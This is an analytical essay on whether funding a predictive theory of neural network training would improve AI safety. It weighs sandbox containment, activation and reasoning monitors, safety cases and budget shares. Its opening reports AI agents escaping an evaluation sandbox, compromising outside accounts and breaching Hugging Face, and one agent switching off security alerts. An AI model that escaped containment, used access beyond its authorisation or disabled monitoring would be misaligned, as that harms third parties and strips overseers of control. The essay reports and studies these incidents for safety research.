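In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. They compromised outside accounts while trying to complete their assignment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run while it strengthened its controls. In September, another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused similar work.

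There were other cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is a plaintiff's figure, but OpenAI itself has admitted to other incidents, including unauthorised activity on Australian government websites.

Better containment would have stopped both the July and the September escapes, and OpenAI did not need a theory of training to see that a sandbox should have no way out. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Developers can attack the sandbox harder than they expect the model in training to and see whether anything gets out, much as boiler inspectors used a pressure pump. However, the next model may be a better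 attacker than any model available for the test.

Faster detection would also have helped. OpenAI's monitoring system now looks for suspicious patterns in a model's activations, has other models review its reasoning and tool use, and has investigative agents read the whole record if necessary. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July activity through this system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

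That replay slightly overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI already knew what the attack had looked like. The September escape was a fairer test, since it happened while the system was running. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the model did reach the internet, and a more capable one might do serious harm in 15 minutes.

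To predict the July escape, a theory of training would have had to forecast that the agents could break out and that they would be inclined to. Developers can test the ability directly. Alignment researchers want a theory to forecast dispositions such as the inclination to escape, and with that forecast OpenAI might have changed the agents' rewards before the evaluation. But a sensible developer would have secured the sandbox even if a theory had predicted good behaviour, so a successful theory would still have added little to safety in this case.

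Other incidents look like misunderstandings that no theory would plausibly have predicted. One OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it interpreted this as covering monitoring notifications. The company found this by observing the agent on real tasks, and testers could now include a similar instruction.

Containment will become less effective as models do more useful work, because that work requires access. A model that manages a company's accounts, for example, can't be isolated from them. OpenAI expects to depend more on alignment as it gives models broader access, and a forecast of what a model is inclined to do would then be much more useful than it was in July.

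### Judging interpretability by results

Some researchers want to look inside models without waiting for a full theory of how they work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems where it could check its progress on today's models. In one of his examples, Anthropic researchers studying test awareness in Claude Sonnet steered the model by changing its activations, and this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

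*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement of this approach, recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety goal, and judging methods by how well they do on it. It advises researchers to try the simplest tools first, such as prompting the model, reading its reasoning or steering it, and to design new ones only when these fail. The team allows curiosity-driven research, but advises setting a time limit and then checking the result against a proxy task.

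This avoids a weakness of each camp. Behavioural testers have trouble with a model that hides what it has noticed, and theorists can work for years on idealised networks without learning whether their results apply to a real model. But success on a proxy task is evidence only about that task. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's research, mentions a study in which metagaming appeared to draw on several overlapping processes. If so, steering along one direction may remove only part of a model's awareness of a test.

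*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that pragmatic interpretability research takes the extra work of looking inside a model, yet has to compete with methods that don't. The research that continues is whatever performed best in that comparison, which may not be what taught researchers how the model works. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further and argues that the most important breakthroughs hardly ever come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world.

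That is true, but the same could be said of any theory that came to nothing. The scaling rule μP is a better test of the argument because it comes from deep learning. By 2022 it would easily have met the DeepMind team's standard, but the earlier work on random networks that led to it might not have survived a strict time limit.

### What a safety case for training would have to show

To justify a training run in advance, a developer would have to combine all this evidence in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for AI. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, so it aims for a clear argument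 that others can check, ideally one that gives an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published initial guidelines that apply the idea to reinforcement learning runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as their main parts. Developers would review their training data for tasks that reward cheating, and block a run if the model recognised tests too often. They would attack their own sandboxes using unfinished versions of the model, and keep records that no agent could alter. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家, several senior managers could each veto a run, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

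OpenAI says it is building towards safety cases, but that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines contain no equivalent of an engineer's calculation of the load on a wing.

A few of the recommendations rest on predictions about training, but those predictions are only verbal rules. OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions from people who monitor that reasoning. It also wants developers to be able to trace every case where a misaligned model generated data or graded answers. The subliminal learning theorem gives one reason for the tracing. But developers could have found both rules by experiment.

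In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources, to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo, will have six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo will assess. These claims are the closest thing yet to a specification of what a safety case would have to establish about a model's dispositions.

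| Claim | Evidence that assessors can examine | What a theory of training might add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training data, rewards, records of interventions | Whether subversion could arise without any reward for it |
| Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not elicit it | Test results, the assessors' own attempts | Which untested situations are most likely to change behaviour |
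| Models have not attempted it during internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | Very little |
| Reasoning behind it would be detectable | Checks on how well monitors can read the model's reasoning | Which kinds of training make the reasoning harder to read |

A theory would help most with the claim about training. An assessor can check the rewards for anything that favoured subversion, but emergent misalignment shows that finding nothing would not establish the claim.

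Mowshowitz thinks developers should do everything listed in OpenAI's guidelines, but doubts that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about any argument that works by listing risks, since it covers only the listed risks. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons.

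In November, OpenAI wrote that it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". At this stage, its case for a training run is mainly that the model could not do much damage even if it tried. A theory of how networks learn would do little to strengthen that claim.

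## Is the bet worth its cost?

Supporters want to fund a theory of training now because it would take years to build, even though it would add little to today's containment and monitoring. But the work may fail or come too late, and it uses people and money that could go to audits. Although nobody can put firm numbers on these risks, calculating with invented ones helps identify which disagreements affect whether the bet is worthwhile.

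### A chance of about 2 per cent

The full payoff requires four claims to be true. The table gives the probability of each claim assuming the claims above it hold, so multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the claims to be independent. All the figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Chance | Range a reasonable person might give | Overall chance across that range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A theory that predicts dispositions is possible | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.8% to 3.8% |
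| It arrives in time | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.5% to 5.4% |
| It covers the training methods then in use | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| It adds something that tests cannot | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.1% to 3.0% |

Multiplying the central figures gives 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0225, about 2 per cent. The first figure, 0.3, is low because theorists have predicted learning rates and sharpness but have never predicted a disposition. The second, 0.25, is low because many forecasters expect dangerous systems before the theorists themselves expect to have the theory.

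Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but timing can change it most, because it has the most room to rise and people disagree about it most. If the theory were certain to arrive in time, the overall chance would be 9 per cent. Someone who gives the theory a 5 per cent chance of arriving within three years and a 60 per cent chance of arriving within 20, and thinks the three-year deadline is twice as likely as the 20-year one, would put the timing factor at 0.23.

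A longer wait also gives developers more time to change their methods. If the timing factor rose to 0.6 but the chance that the theory covers the methods then in use fell to 0.35, the overall chance would be 3.8 per cent instead of 5.4.

### Some of the money, but not most of it

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent and a full theory would halve it. A 2.25 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 5 percentage points amounts to an average cut of about 0.11 points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that would save more than 110,000 lives on average, which would justify far more funding than theorists have received.

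But the same calculation makes nearly all alignment research look well worth its cost, so it doesn't show how a funder should divide a budget. A better monitoring system with a 50% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point would reduce it by 0.5 points in expectation, more than four times as much as the theory. To divide the budget, a funder needs to know how much one more researcher would add in each area.

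The first people to work on a problem usually add the most, since they can take the most promising questions. Suppose every doubling of the number of theorists reduces the risk by 0.05 points. Thirty recruits would reduce it by 0.05 points if they joined a field of 30, but by only about 0.004 if they joined a field of 500. So a bet that will probably fail can still be worth funding while few people are working on it.

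The same assumption gives a rule for dividing the budget. If doubling spending on theory adds *a* points and doubling spending on everything else (tests, audits, monitoring and containment) adds *b*, theory's best share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), because the last pound spent on each then adds the same amount. If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.5, theory should get one-eleventh of the budget, or about 9 per cent. A funder who raised that to 80 per cent would gain about 0.16 points from theory and lose about 1.1 points from everything else. Theory should get half the budget only if doubling spending on it added as much as doubling spending on everything else.

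The value of funding theory also depends on what the rest of the budget funds. A theory that takes 15 years to develop is useful only if other safeguards prevent a catastrophe until then.

The rule assumes smooth, diminishing returns, which theory may not have. Daniel Murfet told Filan in 2024 that experimenters get results roughly in proportion to their effort, whereas a theorist may solve one problem and suddenly be able to explain many things. If so, a team that is too small may produce almost nothing, and funders would do better to give a few groups enough money than to spread small grants widely.

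How much other alignment work the bet displaces also depends on who works on the theory. Murfet was a pure mathematician who found his old research hard to justify once he believed machines would soon do it for a few cents. Someone like him gives up less alignment work by choosing theory than an experienced auditor would.

### Payoffs that need no complete theory

Theorists might produce useful tools long before they could predict whether a model will be honest. Better measurement tools are the closest to being ready. Timaeus (2025) reports estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC), singular learning theory's measure of complexity, in models with billions of weights. Its researchers had worried that large models would need an impractically large number of samples, but a few hundred often gave consistent results. In 2024, though, Murfet said it was a mystery why the sampling method worked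 as well as it did even in deep linear networks.

Timaeus planned two applications with the UK AI Security Institute. One would use the theory to tell whether a model's test score came from memorising answers or from learning something general. The other would look for the theoretical limit on compressing a model's weights, because a developer that caps the data leaving its servers needs to know how small a useful stolen copy could be.

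Timaeus hoped to show concrete safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months of that early 2025 announcement. It also hoped to use its techniques on models with tens of billions of weights, and possibly hundreds of billions. Wang and Murfet's patterning experiments, which produced the theory's best published predictions in 2026, used a language model with about 3 million weights. Measuring a large model is easier than steering its training, so Timaeus may have progressed faster on measurement.

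Work on the theory might also help researchers tell which of a model's learned patterns would survive a change of situation. Murfet reasons that a model that sees enough of the world may learn arithmetic deeply, because many things in the world follow its rules. The patterns that developers add with human feedback explain much less of the data, and he suspects that training writes them less firmly into the network. If so, the model might keep its abilities but lose its good behaviour when conditions change. Murfet told Filan that he had little support for this account yet, but he hopes theorists can develop measures of how firmly a network holds each structure. Interpretability researchers could use such measures even if nobody could predict the structures in advance.

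Data attribution could be useful sooner. Besides the learning coefficient, singular learning theory has a second main quantity, the singular fluctuation, which is related to how the losses on different examples vary together as the weights vary around their trained values. It is closely related to older methods for estimating how much each example influenced a model, and Murfet expects it to reveal finer structure than the LLC does. Developers could use better attribution to trace a fault to the data that caused it, as Anthropic did with the dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

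Theory can also remove bad arguments. Some alignment researchers have reasoned that training favours whatever goal has the shortest description, and have drawn alarming conclusions from this. Murfet thinks it is simply wrong to treat a Bayesian learner's preference as roughly a preference for short descriptions. In his example, which uses Turing machines, an idealised kind of computer, the learner also favours programs that still work after small errors, so shortness alone does not determine which program it prefers. He does not claim that neural networks behave the same way, and he thinks the alarming conclusions may still be right for other reasons.

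Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are taking a different approach to the third claim. They are testing a new optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution, whereas theorists usually try to explain the optimisers that developers already use. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they will test it at meaningful scale and try to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. If it worked, theorists could predict more about a training run without first explaining SGD. Developers would still have to adopt it, and they probably would not unless it trained models about as well as their current optimisers.

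These by-products could add a lot to the value of the bet. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they reduce the risk by 0.3 points, the expected reduction is 0.09 points. That is nearly as much as the 0.11 from a complete theory, and it could come within a few years. If by-products doubled the value of each extra theorist, the best share of the budget to spend on theory would rise from one-eleventh to one-sixth.

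### Whether theory could do harm

Nate Soares expects a science of AI to advance capabilities before it solves alignment. If researchers understood how networks learn, they could use that understanding to build more powerful ones, and companies would have a strong incentive to do so.

One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, replies that making a network generalise as people want takes different knowledge from rebuilding it as a far more efficient machine. The first requires knowing an architecture and a training plan that reliably produce a few large-scale properties, while the second would require understanding the network's algorithms in detail. This reply fails if nobody can control the large-scale properties without understanding the algorithms. The commenter thinks it is too early to conclude that nobody can, but the record on dispositions does not rule out that possibility.

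The scaling rule μP supports Soares's concern, because it makes large training runs cheaper to tune and doesn't directly help alignment. The harm is probably modest, since developers can also tune large runs without it.

Murfet told Filan that he was still very uncertain whether singular learning theory would advance capabilities, and that his answer could look foolish within six months if a new direction opened up. His answer depends on whether AI progress will stall. He thinks his work could do damage mainly if developers need a deep insight to reach human-level systems, because a better theory of learning could provide it. If present methods are enough, companies will get there anyway and theorists add little to the danger. Filan suggested asking whether alignment needs a deep insight too, which gives four cases.

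| | Alignment needs theory | Alignment does not need theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Capabilities need theory** | Depends on which it helps more | Theory mostly does harm |
| **Capabilities do not need theory** | Theory is most valuable | Depends on which it helps more |

Murfet leans towards the bottom left. He said that capabilities had needed essentially no theory, while experiments had not yet helped alignment a great deal. He suspects that developers' success with deep learning has made them overconfident about alignment. He thinks deep learning worked because the problem was in some sense easy, so their success is poor evidence that the same approach will solve a different kind of problem. Filan answered that many people are optimistic because they think the key to alignment is in the data and developers only have to find a way to use it.

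Evidence since 2024 supports the first half of Murfet's judgement better than the second. Models have kept improving quickly without a theory of training, but experiments have also helped with alignment, at least where people could measure the fault. For example, AI agents found ways to reduce ten known failures. Murfet said he would value theory less if experimental work in the large companies were solving the core problems while capabilities stalled, but neither has clearly happened. He would work on theory in the meantime, because he thinks it would be embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it with a few years of hard thought.

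Even an unlikely harm can outweigh the benefit. In the illustration, the full theory and its by-products were worth about 0.2 points. A 10 per cent chance that theorists would restart stalled progress, and so add 2 points to the risk, would cancel that benefit. Funders can reduce this harm through the topics they choose. Murfet and his colleagues say they favour directions that seem to help alignment more than capabilities. UK AISI's call for research on learning theory is less selective. It includes a question about the LLC and honesty, but also one about why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, and the answer to that is mostly useful for training stronger models.

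### What funders are spending

Until recently, very little money went into this work. Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people, expected to grow to up to 12, and had about $2.5 million for the year. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) lists two grants, totaling $1,557,000, that Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, recommended in January 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Timaeus grants equal about 13 per cent of that total, within the range of one-eleventh to one-sixth.

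Theorists are cheap compared with training runs. In 2026 Timaeus advertised research jobs paying $80,000 to $200,000 a year, so ten researchers would cost at most $2 million a year before overheads and computing. Qualified people are hard to find. Murfet said in 2024 that basically only three people working on singular learning theory, including him and a doctoral student, had a strong background in geometry.

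The British government became a significant funder in July 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, including learning theory. It argues that without a predictive theory, developers are building very capable AI by trial and error. It hopes a theory would let them intervene before a model does harm and before they have paid for the training.

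In February 2026 the institute announced its first 60 grants, from more than 800 applications across 466 institutions. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Only some of this money supports theories of training, because the projects also cover economics, cognitive science and other fields. Besides the Stanford optimiser, the fund supports a project close to the kind of theory the bet is about. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's plan for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk.

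Theorists who missed the first round may need to find other funding. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave summer 2026 as the expected date for new applications, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. The institute still expects to run other academic grants.

Resolution's $160 million grant is 64 times Timaeus's 2025 budget and more than four times the Alignment Project fund, at the exchange rate Transformer used. Although not all of the money will go to a theory of training, funders can no longer assume that the field is short of money. A new grant would probably add more by supporting researchers outside Resolution who disagree with its approach, or by paying for independent tests of its predictions.

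### Who recommends what

Lawrence Chan, who wrote the sceptical review of learning mechanics, thinks the field should invest much more in theory. He complains that academics responded to the failure of the old generalisation guarantees by lowering their ambitions until the work no longer interested him. He thinks people should doubt any theory that claims to explain large parts of deep learning until it offers a clear new insight that the older theory lacked or produces interesting experimental results. Singular learning theory meets his standard because it shows that the older theory used the wrong notion of generalisation and ignored the many directions in which weights can change without affecting the loss.

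A commenter told Chan that he was judging theory too early, because physicists before the Second World War could not fully explain the sun either, but their methods led to theories that could. Chan replied that those physicists already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy. He said that deep learning theorists have scaling laws, which he compares to the known relationships between a star's mass, brightness and temperature, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems. If he is right, theory needs more money because the basic discoveries are still missing, but that is also a reason to expect them to take a long time.

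A reviewer on the Alignment Forum calls developmental interpretability one of the most interesting alignment agendas because it tackles deep learning directly and combines mathematics with experiment. But the reviewer doubts that its researchers should focus mainly on sudden changes in training. The reviewer would give more weight to explaining why networks generalise, which singular learning theory might do whether or not such changes are common. The reviewer also wants closer study of how sudden changes in a Bayesian learner differ from those in SGD. A funder who agreed would support work on generalisation and on SGD before paying for more catalogues of training stages.

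The Alignment Forum agenda that called this work a bet on neural networks and SGD also warns that not everyone should join it, since alignment researchers ought to back several approaches. Its author suggests that one person follow academic research on deep learning full time and explain what it means for safety. Academics have often done most of the technical work already. The job would cost one salary and carry little risk of speeding up capabilities, because the results are already public.

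Funders can also make later grants depend on a test. Suppose a funder gave theorists two years to beat the four-number forecaster of Chen, Lee and colleagues on new datasets. Assume they have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if a theory of dispositions is possible, and a 5 per cent chance, by luck or by some other route, if it is not. Success would raise the chance that such a theory is possible from 30 to about 81 per cent, and the chance of the full payoff from about 2 to 6 per cent. Failure would lower these chances to about 18 and 1.4 per cent. The theorists could run this test on open models for a small part of Resolution's grant.
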